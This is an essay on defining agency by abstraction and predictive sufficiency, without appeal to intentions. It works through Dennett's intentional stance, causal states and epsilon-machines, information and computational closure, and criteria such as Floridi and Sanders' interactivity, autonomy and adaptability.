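# Defining agency by abstraction and prediction, without appeal to intentions

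## What a definition of agency has to do

An agent is something that can act. People are agents, most writers would include cats, and many would include some machines, but stones and clouds of gas are not agents. Philosophers usually explain the difference by intention, a mental state of being set on doing something, which guides action and plans. A different approach starts from the fact that one can often predict what a person, an animal or a machine will do while ignoring nearly everything that happens inside it. Perhaps that is enough to define an agent without mentioning intentions.

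An engineer can describe a machine running a chess program by the voltages on its wires and how each one changes the next. A programmer can describe the program by its code, the rules that turn a position into a move. The program's opponent will probably look at the board, work out which reply would serve the program best, and expect that one. All three descriptions can be right at once. Circuits and code don't seem to make the program an agent, since a pocket calculator has both. The aim of winning looks like a better candidate, but the opponent supplied that aim herself, without examining how the program works.

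### The standard view

Most philosophers of action would say that the opponent's description makes the program an agent only if real intentions lie behind it. On the standard conception, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* entry, a being is capable of agency if and only if it can act intentionally. This conception goes back largely to two authors. Anscombe (1957), in *Intention*, identified intentional actions as those of which it makes sense to ask "Why?", where the answer sought is a reason for acting. The question does not apply if the person replies "I did not know I was doing that". Her main example is a man working a pump handle. With the same movements, he is moving his arm, filling a house's water tank and poisoning the people who live there, and he may be acting intentionally under some of those descriptions but not others.

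Davidson turned this into a criterion of agency in a 1971 essay, reprinted in *Essays on Actions and Events* (Davidson 2001), which compares three ways a person might spill her coffee. She may spill it on purpose, she may empty her cup on purpose thinking that it holds tea, or somebody may jog her hand. The spill is her action in the first two cases but not in the third. According to Davidson, this is because what she did in the first two cases was intentional under at least one description. In the second case, she meant to empty the cup, and emptying the cup and spilling the coffee are one event, so she is the agent of the spill even though she thought the cup held tea.

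The standard theory, also largely Davidson's work, adds a causal account to the standard conception. On this theory, an action is intentional when the right mental states (desires, beliefs, intentions) cause it in the right way. Philosophers have found it very hard to specify what "the right way" is.

Davidson was not satisfied with his own criterion. He wrote that it explains something obscure by something more obscure, and he wanted "a mark of agency that does not use the concept of intention". He saw a hint that one might exist in the fact that whether the woman spilled the coffee intentionally depends on how one describes the event, but whether the spill was her action does not. This suggests that agency is the simpler notion. He tried causation next. If I poison your grapefruit and you die, I count as having killed you because my putting the poison there caused your death. But causation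 of this kind only extends agency from one event to its effects, and cannot explain what made the first bodily movement my action. Either my causing the movement is a further event, which also needs explaining, or "I caused it" is just another way of saying that I did it. In the introduction to the collection, Davidson conceded that his request for an analysis of agency had gone unanswered.

An older Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry ranks the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's example of a spider going about its business as goal-directed activity, below intentional action. If the spider is an agent of some kind, the standard conception covers only some kinds of agency.

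### Dennett's three stances

Daniel Dennett's *Intentional Systems* (1971) considers how someone playing against a chess program could predict its moves, and distinguishes three stances for doing so. From the physical stance, one predicts from the machine's physical state and the laws of nature. In principle one could trace the energy of a keystroke through to the printed reply, but there are too many variables to do this in practice, and people mostly keep the stance for breakdowns ("it isn't plugged in"). From the design stance, one ignores the physical make-up and assumes that each part does its job. For example, *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) notes that a glance at an alarm clock's dial is enough to know when it will ring, whether it runs on a spring or a battery.

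Someone playing against a chess program usually takes the intentional stance towards it. Taking this stance means treating a thing as a rational agent, working out what it ought to believe given its place in the world and what it ought to want, and expecting it to do whatever would further those wants. The chess player has to assume that the program works as designed and that the design is good enough to find the best move. Either assumption can be wrong, and the player can't tell from the stance itself. The stances don't exclude one another, so the same person can use the intentional stance to play against the machine, the design stance to improve it and the physical stance to repair it.

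Dennett defined a believer as a system whose behaviour one can predict "reliably and voluminously" using the intentional stance, and held that there is nothing more to being one. This definition already rests on prediction, so why does it still use the words "belief" and "desire"?

Dennett's choice of words matters less than it seems to. He uses "intentional" as a technical term for states that are about something, as a belief is about the weather, and his first footnote distinguishes this from the ordinary sense of intending to do something. He accepts that someone who talks about a computer's information store and goal specifications will make the same predictions as someone who talks about its beliefs and desires, but he thinks the first set of terms is just as intentional as the second. A person who owns an encyclopaedia in a language she cannot read has the information in one sense,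 but nobody could use it to predict her behaviour. To predict what the computer will do, we have to assume that its information affects what it does and that it is directed at its goals.

Dennett's argument against the behaviourist B. F. Skinner strengthens the point. Skinner wanted laws that link stimuli to bodily movements without using mental terms. Suppose someone trains a mouse to take exactly four steps forward and press a bar with its nose, then moves the bar an inch further away. If the law were about movements, the mouse would jab its nose into empty air, but everyone expects it to take a fifth step. Describing the response by its effect (the bar goes down) handles this case but fails in others. A man trained to press the button under the longer of two pictures would then have to be immune to optical illusions about length, because he was trained to pick the longer picture, not the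 one that looks longer.

These are thought experiments, though nobody is likely to dispute their results. They show that a theorist can remove the word "belief" and still rely on the concept, but they don't quite show that this reliance is unavoidable. A rule linking what reaches the man's eyes to the button he presses would cover the illusion without mentioning beliefs. Dennett would reply that such regularities can't be found in outward behaviour and must be sought in the inner design. But he also held that a theorist who uses mental vocabulary takes out a "loan of intelligence", and has to repay it by finding mechanisms that account for the intelligence assumed.

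### Abstraction and predictive sufficiency

Describing a system by its code instead of its circuits, or by its aims instead of its code, leaves out detail. This is abstraction, or coarse-graining, which groups many detailed states of a system into one and ignores the differences between them. *Prestatability in the Macroscopic Limit* (2026) uses a formal version that divides the set of all complete microscopic states into non-overlapping blocks, which together cover the whole set, and treats states in the same block as the same. Any such division counts as an abstraction, so most abstractions in this sense are useless. *Public Static What is Abstraction* adds that, to be useful, the coarse model must still support reliable predictions about some aspects of the system.

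A sealed canister of gas shows how much one can drop. A full description would give the position and velocity of every molecule. A technician reads off pressure, volume and temperature and ignores the rest. For an ideal gas near equilibrium she loses nothing by it, as Shalizi and Moore, in *What Is a Macrostate?*, point out: no forecast of those three quantities can beat one that starts from their present values. A description has predictive sufficiency when, as here, adding the dropped details would not improve prediction of the chosen behaviour. (Shalizi and Moore find such descriptions by way of causal states, sets of past histories that all give the same probabilities for the future.)

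The word "chosen" matters in that definition because the technician's three numbers are sufficient for predicting the gauge reading but nearly useless for locating a particular molecule. Similarly, the chess program's aim of winning is not sufficient for predicting its next move. A typical position has many legal moves, of which Dennett estimates perhaps half a dozen are worth considering, and the intentional stance often cannot narrow the choice further. Somebody who could run the code would predict the move better, but reading the code adds very little if the question is only whether the program will give away its queen for nothing. Dennett finds the same with stock traders. Nobody can foresee their exact trades, but it is quite predictable that they will not buy utilities today.

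Few things can be summarized as well as the gas, but nobody considers it an agent. So a definition of agency may include predictive sufficiency, but it must also require something else.

### Three readings of "without appeal to intentions"

A definition of agency can avoid appealing to intentions in more than one sense, and people who argue about whether it succeeds often have different senses in mind.

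On what one might call the inner reading, a system can qualify as an agent without having any intentions inside it, so nothing in the chess program's memory has to be an intention. Dennett's definition meets this demand, since it requires only that ascribing beliefs and desires works. Anscombe is closer to him here than one would expect. She argued that calling an action intentional does not mention any extra feature the action had at the time, and that the word "intentional" belongs to a form of description of events. O'Brien, in *Actions and questions*, calls her approach "strikingly social" for a similar reason, because it draws its insight from the questions people can ask about an action rather than from mental states. The causal theory plainly fails to meet the demand of the inner reading.

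Under the stricter vocabulary reading, the definition cannot contain any word for a belief or a goal. Dennett's account fails this requirement, as his dispute with Skinner shows. A softer version allows the word "goal" if it means only an outcome, or a scoring of outcomes, that someone uses to predict a system. Attributing a goal in this sense does not amount to attributing an intention.

On the observer reading, the definition must not refer to the purposes of whoever is predicting. Davidson's criterion fails the other two readings but passes this one, because the spill is the woman's action whatever anyone wants to know about it. Dennett's position is less clear. In 1971 he held that a thing is an intentional system only in relation to the strategies of someone trying to predict it. Ten years later he still thought the choice of stance was free, but insisted that the facts about how well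 a stance succeeds are perfectly objective.

In *Natural abstractions are observer-dependent*, Soto (2024) argued to the researcher John Wentworth that pressure is a useful abstraction only because people care about large-scale patterns, and that someone who cared about one exact particle would have no use for it. Wentworth replied that even for that person, pressure, temperature and volume summarize very nearly everything that an earlier state of the gas reveals about a later one, provided the two are not too close in time. If he is right, some abstractions depend on the system rather than on anyone's interests, though goals may not be among them.

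In a 2009 biological account described by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Barandiaran and colleagues count as a minimal agent any unified entity that is distinct from its surroundings and does something by itself according to a goal or norm. They tie the goal to the organism keeping itself alive through its metabolism. Bacteria qualify, and the account requires neither mental representations nor an observer, so it passes the inner and observer readings. It still needs the word "goal", and it excludes the chess program because the program has no metabolism.

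### Five tests

A definition of agency can go wrong in ways that have little to do with intentions, whichever reading of agency it is meant to capture. Five tests detect most of these failures.

1. It sorts the clear cases correctly. People and cats should come out as agents, and stones and gases should not. The trouble is that clear cases run out quickly. O'Brien (2019), in *Intentional agency*, tries out conditions on a bee that keeps flying at nectar behind a barrier, a cat that gives up on a pigeon when a dog appears, and a computer with states like beliefs and desires. She doubts that the bee is flexible enough, and doubts that the computer itself controls anything. Verdicts on cases like these should count for little either way. A definition that lets in the stone is in real trouble.

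2. It is not circular. Anscombe saw the danger of explaining "action" by "reason for acting" and then the reverse. Dennett describes a similar circle. A man standing under a tree shows that he believes it is raining, but only if he wants to stay dry; and he shows that he wants to stay dry only if he believes the tree will shelter him. Dennett thought that the circle breaks in the long run, because evolution has made creatures that mostly believe and want what they ought to in their circumstances. That is a substantial assumption, and anyone who relies on it should count it as part of the definition.

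3. It does not apply to everything. Everyday talk is no guide here: Alvarez and Hyman, in *Agents and their Actions*, note that people say oxygen rusts iron and call cleaning products agents. Dennett's own test case is the lectern in his lecture room. Suppose it believes that it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. A rational lectern would then stay put, and it does. Dennett's answer is that everyone knew this beforehand and that he had tailored the beliefs and desires to fit. Abstractions are open to the same trick. One can lump every state of a gas into a single block and predict, correctly, that the gas will still be in that block tomorrow, an example from Shalizi and Moore. Or one can draw the map first and then ask only the questions it happens to answer.

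4. It holds under changed conditions. The dial of an alarm clock is an excellent guide until somebody pumps the clock full of liquid helium. No description survives everything, but one that fits only the behaviour already on record has predicted nothing. A commenter on *Grokking the Intentional Stance* proposes requiring that the stance also work in situations nobody has yet observed, and adds that this will take further assumptions about how the system works inside.

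5. It states what it depends on. Shalizi and Moore are a good model. Their large-scale states of a gas depend on which quantities observers can measure, which is a fact about the observers, and on how the gas evolves, which is not. *Grokking the Intentional Stance* recommends the same candour about agency: stop debating whether a system is an agent, and ask how much sense it makes for a given observer to treat it as one. For agency the list of dependencies is longer than for gases. Someone has to choose where the system ends and its surroundings begin, which variables to track, and what may count as a goal. Together these choices make up the frame, and two people who disagree about a thermostat may have nothing to argue about except their frames.

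## Drawing the boundary and finding which details can be ignored

Before anyone can predict a system, they have to decide what belongs to it. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) recounts the physicist Niels Bohr's example of a person wielding a stick. Depending on the activity, the stick can count as part of the person, who acts and observes with it, or as part of the surroundings. Suppose a woman uses the stick to tap her way across a dark room. She finds the wall with the far end of the stick, so it is natural to put the boundary at that end and treat taps on the wall as her outputs. If she weighs the stick in her hand to decide whether to keep it, the boundary belongs at her skin, and the stick is an object she is examining.

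*On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* (Jiang, 2019) shows how much depends on this choice in reinforcement learning, the study of programs that learn by trial and error from rewards. Such a program follows a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each output for every history of inputs and outputs. In one of Jiang's examples, a program learns a video game from the pictures on the screen. Engineers often shrink the pictures before the program's neural network processes them. One can count the shrinking as the program's first step or as part of the game. The machine runs identically either way, but several of the quantities that theorists use to describe it change, including the optimal policy, which is the policy that earns the most reward.

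Suppose a game ends in a lottery, and good play raises the chance of winning from a half towards one. Jiang redescribes the lottery so that the game ends in one of two hidden states, each with its own winning button. Good play makes one of these states more likely. A program that cannot see the hidden state does best by playing well and then pressing the button for the likelier state. If the boundary is moved so that the player observes the hidden state, the optimal player always presses the right button and wins, so it gains nothing by playing well beforehand. Recordings of this player would be useless to a program that must learn the game without seeing the hidden state.

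In every reinforcement learning problem, we can draw the boundary at an extreme where nothing is left to chance. If the game runs on a computer, its chance events come from a pseudorandom number generator, and we can count the generator's state as part of what the player observes. The optimal policy then relies on knowing every roll of the dice in advance.

Other quantities, such as the average reward that a fixed policy earns, stay the same wherever one draws the boundary. Anybody can measure that average by letting the program play many times, without deciding where the boundary lies. So the boundary matters less for describing what a system does than for working out what it would be best for the system to do. Predicting a system by its goal requires working out what would be best, so the prediction may change when the boundary moves, even though nothing in the machine has changed. Abel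 and colleagues use Jiang's result to argue that every judgement of agency is relative to a frame.

### Attempts to derive the boundary

Some researchers have tried to use information theory to calculate where a system ends, based on how things behave. The theory's basic quantity is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit. The mutual information between two things is the average amount by which learning one reduces uncertainty about the other.

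Ay, Bertschinger and colleagues (2006) proposed to measure a system's autonomy by how much its present state helps predict its next state once the history of the environment is known. A weathervane scores close to zero, since anyone who knows the wind knows where the vane will point. The measure works badly for a system that controls its environment completely, because the environment's history then contains the effects of everything the system did, and taking that history as given leaves the system with a score of zero. For such cases they leave out the environment and use the mutual information between successive states of the system.

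Most systems of interest lie between these extremes. *Autonomy* (2008), the published version of the paper, concedes that when system and environment influence each other, it is ambiguous which caused the observed correlations. Knowing how the two interact resolves the ambiguity in some cases but not all. Suppose that a switch will be on at the next step exactly when its present position differs from that of a switch outside, and that each position is as random as a coin toss. Knowing only one position doesn't help predict the switch's next position, but knowing both predicts it exactly, so there is no sensible way to say how much each contributes.

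A related idea is information closure. A system is informationally closed towards its environment when no new information flows in from outside, which is roughly how *A Systems-Theoretical Formalization of Closed Systems* (2023) defines the term. The environment may still be informative about the system's next state, provided that the system's present state already contains the same information. If S is the system's present state, S′ its next state and E the environment's present state, then

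I(S′; S) + I(S′; E | S) = I(S′; E) + I(S′; S | E)

where I stands for mutual information and the bar means "given". Each side adds up everything that S and E together reveal about S′. The left side starts with the system and adds what is new in the environment, and the right side does it the other way round. Closure means that the term I(S′; E | S) is zero.

A stone on a shelf is closed in this sense because hardly anything around it affects its next state. *The Information Theory of Individuality* (2014) therefore measures non-trivial closure as the difference I(S′; E) − I(S′; E | S). This difference is large when the environment predicts the system's next state but adds little to what the system's current state already predicts. The stone scores zero, and an animal that wakes shortly before dawn every day scores well. But a correctly set clock also scores well. The sun's position predicts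 where the hour hand will be next, and the hand's present position predicts it equally well, so the score is as high as it can be even though the clock and the sun do not affect each other.

These measures also need someone to choose the boundary between system and environment. Ay and colleagues began with this division but later questioned whether it was as "seemingly innocent" as it looked. One could compute the score for every possible division and keep those that score highest, but judging by the clock example, many of the resulting systems would not be agents.

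In *Formal approaches to a definition of agents*, Biehl (2018) tried to identify which patterns count as things. A good test case is the glider in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to one simple rule. A glider is a small pattern that reappears a little further along every few steps, so a boundary around a fixed set of cells would soon no longer contain it. Biehl looks instead for patterns that extend over space and time, and requires every part of the pattern to make every other part more probable. The test is to split the pattern into parts and compare its actual probability with the probability it would have if the parts were independent. For example, two lamps that always match, and are each on half the time, are both on with probability 1/2. If they were independent, that probability would be 1/4, so the pattern is twice as probable, a gain of one bit.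 The comparison is repeated for every way of splitting the pattern, and the lowest result is kept.

Biehl's motivation is that parts of living organisms occur on their own much more rarely than whole organisms do. He judges whole stretches of time at once because methods that pick out structures step by step have trouble telling which glider is which after two collide. Biehl acknowledges two large limitations. The calculation requires serious approximations for large systems, and soap bubbles pass the test just as organisms do. The thesis then defines action and perception for the patterns that pass, but doesn't cover the pursuit of goals.

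I think these methods can narrow down where to put the boundary but don't remove the need to choose one. They pick out things that hold together or retain information about their own past, which is a much larger class than agents. Anyone defining agency will have to choose a boundary, state it, and see what follows.

### Sufficient statistics and causal states

Once someone has chosen a boundary and recorded observations of the system, the next problem is to decide how much of that record a forecaster needs to keep. Suppose the record is a series of tosses of a coin with an unknown bias. To forecast further tosses, one needs the number of heads and tails so far, but not their order. A summary that keeps everything in the past that helps predict the future has predictive sufficiency, and statisticians call it a sufficient statistic. It has as much mutual information with the future as the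 entire past does, which is the most any summary can have.

Shalizi and Crutchfield (2001), in *Computational Mechanics*, show how to define the smallest summary of this kind. Put two pasts in the same group if and only if

P(future | one past) = P(future | other past)

for every possible future of every length. The groups are the causal states. One can picture building them in stages. Start by grouping the pasts that give the same probabilities for the next observation, split those groups wherever the probabilities for the next two observations differ, then look at the next three, and continue until no further splitting occurs.

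For example, suppose a lamp flashes with probability 1/2 after a dark step and always stays dark for one step after a flash. There are infinitely many possible pasts but only two causal states, because the forecast depends only on whether the lamp has just flashed. A fair coin has a single causal state, because every past leads to the same forecast.

The causal states are the coarsest grouping of pasts that predicts perfectly. To see why, suppose that another grouping puts pasts from two different causal states into one group. These pasts have different distributions over futures, but the grouping gives them a single forecast, which is at best a blend of the two. A blend of different probability distributions is always more uncertain than the distributions are on average, so this grouping predicts worse. Any grouping that predicts as well as the causal states can therefore only subdivide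 them (ignoring pasts that have zero probability). The causal states are unique in this sense, and Shalizi's overview *Methods and Techniques of Complex Systems Science* describes any other optimal predictor as a disguised version of them.

The ε-machine (epsilon-machine) of a process consists of its causal states and the probabilities of moving between them while producing each observation. The present state and the next observation determine the next state, so a forecaster can update the summary without going back to the record. The entropy of the causal states measures the memory needed, which Shalizi and Crutchfield call the statistical complexity. The lamp spends a third of its time in the "just flashed" state and two thirds in the other, which gives about 0.92 bits. The fair coin requires zero bits, although it is harder to predict. *What Is a Pattern in Statistical Mechanics?* (2026)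 describes statistical complexity as the least information required to reproduce the process. A forecaster who starts watching partway through may need time to work out which state the process is in, and the theory represents this period with additional, transient states.

Despite its name, a causal state need not correspond to any component inside the system, and unless the observations capture everything relevant, it is not guaranteed to predict what would happen if someone interfered. The construction uses only observations and probabilities, so it cannot bring in beliefs or goals unnoticed, which is an advantage when defining agency without intentions.

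### Systems with inputs

The lamp runs by itself, but people, cats and chess programs respond to their surroundings. Applying the same method to all the moves in a chess game would mean tracking everything that helps predict both the program's moves and the opponent's. In *Computational Mechanics of Input-Output Processes*, Barnett and Crutchfield (2014) extended the theory to systems that turn one sequence into another. A past now consists of inputs and outputs, and two pasts belong together when they give the same probabilities for future outputs under every possible sequence of future inputs. Barnett and Crutchfield call the resulting machine an ε-transducer and prove optimality theorems for it too.

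A vending machine that sells a drink for two coins has two causal states, one with a coin waiting and one without, however many customers it has served. A policy, taken literally, would list a response for every sequence of coins since the machine left the factory. The ε-transducer shortens this list by merging all the histories after which the machine would respond in the same way to any later coins.

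### A heater with four states

So far, the forecaster has been discarding parts of the past. Abstraction also discards parts of the present, and the same tools can measure how much this worsens the predictions.

A heating system might have four states: cold-a, cold-b, warm-a and warm-b. The word describes the room, and the letter shows which of two burners is in use. If a cold room turns warm by the next step with probability 0.8 and a warm room turns cold with probability 0.3, whichever burner is in use, someone who only wants to forecast the temperature can ignore the burner. This holds for long forecasts as well as short ones, because the temperature at each step determines the probabilities for the next, however the burners switch.

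Now suppose that burner b is weak, so that cold-b turns warm with probability only 0.4, and that the two cold states are equally likely. A forecaster who sees the burner will say 0.8 or 0.4. One who sees only that the room is cold has to say 0.6, the average. The uncertainty of a yes-or-no event with probability p is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

and the calculation goes as follows:

- Without the burner: H(0.6) = 0.97095 bits.
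- With the burner: ½ H(0.8) + ½ H(0.4) = ½ (0.72193) + ½ (0.97095) = 0.84644 bits.
- Cost of ignoring the burner: 0.97095 − 0.84644 = 0.12451, or about 0.12 bits per step from cold.

Ignoring the burner loses no predictive information in steps that start from warm, because the burner still makes no difference there. If a coin toss picks the burner at every step, the room is cold a third of the time, and the average loss over all steps is about 0.04 bits. The calculation measures this loss, but whether it is small enough to ignore depends on what the forecast is for.

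The information lost by not seeing the burner also depends on how much the forecaster remembers. Suppose the burner stays the same for as long as the room is cold. A room that fails to warm up is then evidence for the weak burner, b. After one failure, the probability of burner b rises from 0.5 to 0.75, the forecast for warming falls to 0.5, and the information lost drops to about 0.09 bits. But leaving out detail can make a description more complicated, because the forecaster now has to count how many steps the room has been cold, which someone who can see the burner never has to do.

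### Information, causal and computational closure

In *Software in the natural world*, Rosas, Geiger and colleagues (2024) present a general theory that covers cases like the heater. They start with software. When a computer runs the instruction c = a + b, the value of c depends on the values of a and b, not on the spins of the electrons in the transistors. They ask when the same is true of systems nobody designed.

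Let X be a fine-grained process, such as the four states of the heater over time, and let Z be a coarse-grained version of it, such as the temperature. There are two natural machines for predicting Z. The first, the ε-machine of Z, groups the pasts of Z by what they imply for the future of Z. The second, the υ-machine (upsilon-machine), which Rosas and colleagues add, groups the pasts of X by what they imply for the future of Z. It uses the full detail of X but keeps only the distinctions that matter for predicting Z.

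When the burners are equally strong, the υ-machine and the ε-machine of the temperature both have two states, cold and warm. When burner b is weak and a coin toss picks the burner at each step, the υ-machine has three states, because cold-a and cold-b now lead to different forecasts, while the ε-machine still has two.

The coarse process Z has information closure when its own past predicts its future as well as the fine past does:

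I(past of Z; future of Z) = I(past of X; future of Z)

Z has causal closure when the states of the two machines correspond one to one, so that every distinction in the fine past that matters for Z also appears in Z's own past. Rosas and colleagues prove that this condition is equivalent to the one on the amount of information, although it looks stronger because it also concerns the structure of the machines.

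If the two machines have matching states, they predict equally well, which proves one direction. The other direction uses the earlier argument about rival groupings, applied across two levels. Suppose that the past of Z predicts Z's future as well as the past of X does. The states of Z's ε-machine are then a perfect summary of the fine past for predicting Z. The υ-machine is the coarsest such summary, so its states must result from merging states of the ε-machine. However, the ε-machine is already the coarsest perfect summary of Z's own past, so merging any two of its states would lose predictive information. The states of the two machines must therefore match one to one.

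Computational closure holds when merging states of the fine level's theory, the ε-machine of X, produces the coarse level's theory, the ε-machine of Z. Rosas and colleagues give the example of a machine made up of two independent machines side by side. To describe just one of them, one can take the description of the whole and delete everything about the other. Closure can fail for an arbitrary abstraction. In one of their counterexamples, a fine process with only two causal states has a coarse version with infinitely many, for the same reason that the forecaster above had to count cold steps.

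If each coarse state depends only on the current fine state, information closure implies computational closure. The probability of a coarse future is the sum of the probabilities of the fine futures that map to it. Two fine pasts that give the same probabilities for every fine future therefore give the same probabilities for every coarse future, so the states of the υ-machine can be formed by merging causal states of X. Under causal closure, the υ-machine is the same as the ε-machine of Z, so the states of the ε-machine can be formed this way too.

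The condition about the current state matters, for example, when a display shows the fine state one step late. Knowing the present fine state helps to predict the display's next reading, so one might expect the display not to be closed.

The proof fails for abstractions that reach back in time. Suppose the fine process is a series of coin tosses. The latest toss determines the next reading, so the υ-machine needs two states. But the coin process has only one causal state, and merging cannot turn one state into two.

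Computational closure does not imply information closure either. In another of their examples, a system has states 1 to 4, and an observer sees only A (for 1 or 2) or B (for 3 or 4). The system always moves into A from states 1 and 3 and into B from 2 and 4, picking either state within A or B with equal probability. The letters look like fair coin tosses to the observer. Such a sequence has a single causal state, and merging everything always gives a single state, so the coarse level is computationally closed. But someone who sees the fine state can predict the next letter with certainty, while the observer lacks one bit of information about it at every step.

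Checking closure from the definition would mean comparing infinitely long pasts and futures. There is a simpler test for Markov chains, processes in which the probabilities for the next state depend only on the present one. A Markov chain is strongly lumpable for a given grouping of its states if the grouped process is also a Markov chain, with the same transition probabilities whatever the starting distribution. To test this, one checks that all the states within a group have the same probability of moving into each group. The heater with equal burners passes because both cold states turn warm with probability 0.8 and both warm states turn cold with probability 0.3. The heater with the weak burner fails because one cold state turns warm with probability 0.8 and the other with probability 0.4.

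Many processes are not Markov chains, but their causal states always form one, so we can apply the test to them instead. Rosas and colleagues show that, under some technical conditions, information closure at the coarse level corresponds to strong lumpability of the causal states. Computational closure needs only weak lumpability, which means the grouped process is a Markov chain for at least one starting distribution. The heater whose weak burner comes on by coin toss is weakly lumpable. Its temperature follows a simple rule on average, but the rule fails for one step if someone starts the system in cold-b.

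The gas from earlier is a more natural example. In the Ehrenfest model, n molecules sit in two connected chambers. At each step, a randomly chosen molecule moves to the other chamber with probability q. If z molecules are in the left chamber, the number there falls by one with probability qz/n and rises by one with probability q(n − z)/n. Neither probability depends on which molecules are where. The count is therefore closed, and a simulation that tracks only the count predicts its changes as well as one that tracks all n positions.

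Most groupings fail the strict test. Few Markov chains are lumpable, and estimating the machines from data is difficult for a large system. For real people and animals, one can expect approximate closure at best, so someone has to decide whether to accept a loss like the heater's 0.12 bits.

### Closed levels without agents

McKenzie (2025), in *Emergence*, counts a level of description as well defined if it has closure. But a closed level can be uninteresting. Suppose the fine process has two independent parts, one with a rich structure and one that is pure noise, like a series of coin tosses. If we ignore the structured part, only the noise is left, and neither its own past nor the past of the whole system helps predict its future. Both pasts provide zero information, so the condition for information closure holds perfectly.

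Rosas and colleagues deal with this case by looking at the machine. The noise has a single causal state, like the useless description that lumps every state of a system together, so they classify it as computationally trivial. The heater would also be trivial if both cold states turned warm with probability 0.7. A room would then be warm at the next step with probability 0.7 whether it was cold or warm now, so its temperature would behave like flips of a weighted coin. Comparing machines also prevents two exact copies of one process from being counted as separate closed levels, because they have the same machine.

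This removes noise but little else. Suppose each cell in a ring will be on at the next step if an odd number of cells among itself and its two neighbours are on now. Whether the total number of lit cells is odd or even never changes, so its current value perfectly predicts its future value. This is not trivial, since the ring could have started either way, and Rosas and colleagues count it as one bit of stored information. By the same standard, a stone that lies on either the left or the right of a path and never moves stores one bit.

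Richer examples don't settle the matter either. A Hopfield network is a simple model of associative memory, in which artificial neurons switch on and off until their activity resembles a stored pattern. To predict how closely the activity will resemble each pattern, one needs to know only how closely it resembles each of them now, not the states of individual neurons. Under certain conditions, simulations of refugee movements also allow later head counts at each location to be predicted from the present counts, without knowing who is where. The closed level then consists of head counts, and the ignored details are individual people, who are agents if anything is.

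The boundary affects these results too. The heating system had no inputs because its boundary enclosed the room, and its temperature had two causal states. Suppose the boundary instead encloses only the heater, which comes on whenever its thermometer reads cold and goes off whenever it reads warm. The temperature is now an input, and the history makes no difference to how the heater will respond to future readings, so its ε-transducer has one causal state. This single state means only that the heater needs no memory. It is not a sign of noise, because the heater's input completely determines its output.

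## Telling agents apart from other systems that can be summarised

Planets and pocket calculators, like gases, are easy to summarise but are not agents. To predict a planet's path over the next century, an astronomer needs only the positions, velocities and masses of the planet, the sun and a few neighbours. Anyone who knows a calculator's code can predict its display. A definition that counts all of these as agents is too broad.

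Several authors have proposed further conditions that don't mention intentions. To compare them, it helps to try each one on the same four things:

- a stone lying in the sun;
- a thermostat that turns a heater on below 19 °C and off above it;
- a chess program that follows fixed code, uses no random numbers and does not learn;
- a bacterium, *E. coli*, looking for food.

The bacterium swims in straight runs, broken by tumbles that leave it pointing in a random direction. It tumbles less often while the concentration of food is rising, so on average it drifts towards the food. If the concentration then stays constant, its receptors adjust and it returns to its usual rate of tumbling.

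A condition for agency must exclude the stone. If it also distinguishes among the other three, it should do so for a reason related to agency.

### Interactivity, autonomy and adaptability

Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, wanted a concept of agent for computer ethics that covers software, animals and organisations without requiring free will or mental states. They count a system as an agent if it is:

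- interactive, meaning that it responds to a stimulus by changing state;
- autonomous, meaning that it can change state without a stimulus;
- adaptable, meaning that it can change the rules by which it changes state.

A system meets these conditions only at a given level of abstraction, which is a finite list of things to observe and the values each can take. For a traffic light, the list might contain only a colour, which can be red, amber or green.

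Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *Levellism and the Method of Abstraction*, show how whether a system counts as an agent depends on which of its features are observed. Someone who looks at a stone for ten seconds from ten metres away will not see it respond to anything. Over a longer period, the stone absorbs heat by day, gives it off at night and slowly erodes, so it is interactive. A swinging pendulum seems autonomous, but neither interactive nor adaptable, to an observer who ignores gravity and air resistance. They say it becomes adaptable if the observer includes air resistance, and interactive if the observer also includes the whistling sound it makes. The pendulum then seems to meet all three conditions for agency, though they don't remark on this.

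The stone can also meet the three conditions. Suppose someone records only the sunshine and the stone's temperature for thousands of years. The stone warms when the sun comes out, and it goes on cooling through the night with no recorded stimulus. As it cracks and shrinks, it warms and cools faster, so the rule linking sunshine to temperature changes. Nothing in the conditions rules out this choice of what to record, though Floridi and Sanders could reply that it is a poor one, since they think different levels of abstraction suit different purposes.

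The thermostat is not an agent because its state changes only when the temperature does. The chess program is interactive, and it is autonomous in that it keeps calculating when nobody has touched the board, but it is not an agent either, because its rules stay the same. Floridi and Sanders say that a program that learns is an agent to a user who cannot see the code, but not to someone who can, because the code shows that it is only following rules.

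Menace is a machine for playing noughts and crosses that Donald Michie described in 1961. It consists of about 300 matchboxes, one for each position, and each box holds coloured beads that stand for possible moves. To choose a move, the operator draws a bead at random from the box for the current position. After a loss, the operator removes the beads that Menace played, and after a win or a draw adds more of the same colours. Someone who watches a long tournament sees Menace change how it plays, but someone who also counts the beads sees that the rule for choosing a move stays the same and only the contents of the boxes change.

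Any changing rule can be redescribed as a fixed one by treating whatever changes as part of the system's state. A system is therefore adaptable at a given level of abstraction only if the observer has left out something that affects its behaviour. Causal states leave out nothing that helps predict the future, and the probabilities of moving between them are fixed, so a system described by its causal states is not adaptable. A forecaster who summarised Menace's past games in this way, or a person's past, would not see anything adapt. On this definition, a system can stop counting as an agent when an observer gets better at forecasting it. This is awkward for anyone who hopes to find agents by looking for good predictions.

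The difference between the user's view and the designer's affects who is responsible for a program's actions. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* argues, against Floridi and Sanders, that a program controlled by an unmodifiable table is not a moral agent from the designer's view, and that the designer is fully responsible for what it does.

Figà-Talamanca, in *From AI to Octopi and Back*, objects that the three conditions count too many systems as agents, even when the observer chooses a sensible level of abstraction. About three fifths of an octopus's nervous system is in its tentacles, and a severed tentacle keeps its reflexes for up to three hours. When an octopus fetches food, the tentacle's own nerves, not the brain, determine where it bends. The tentacle is interactive because it responds to touch and chemicals, autonomous because it moves without instructions from the brain, and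 adaptable because it probably stores patterns of movement acquired through experience. Figà-Talamanca nevertheless denies that it is an agent.

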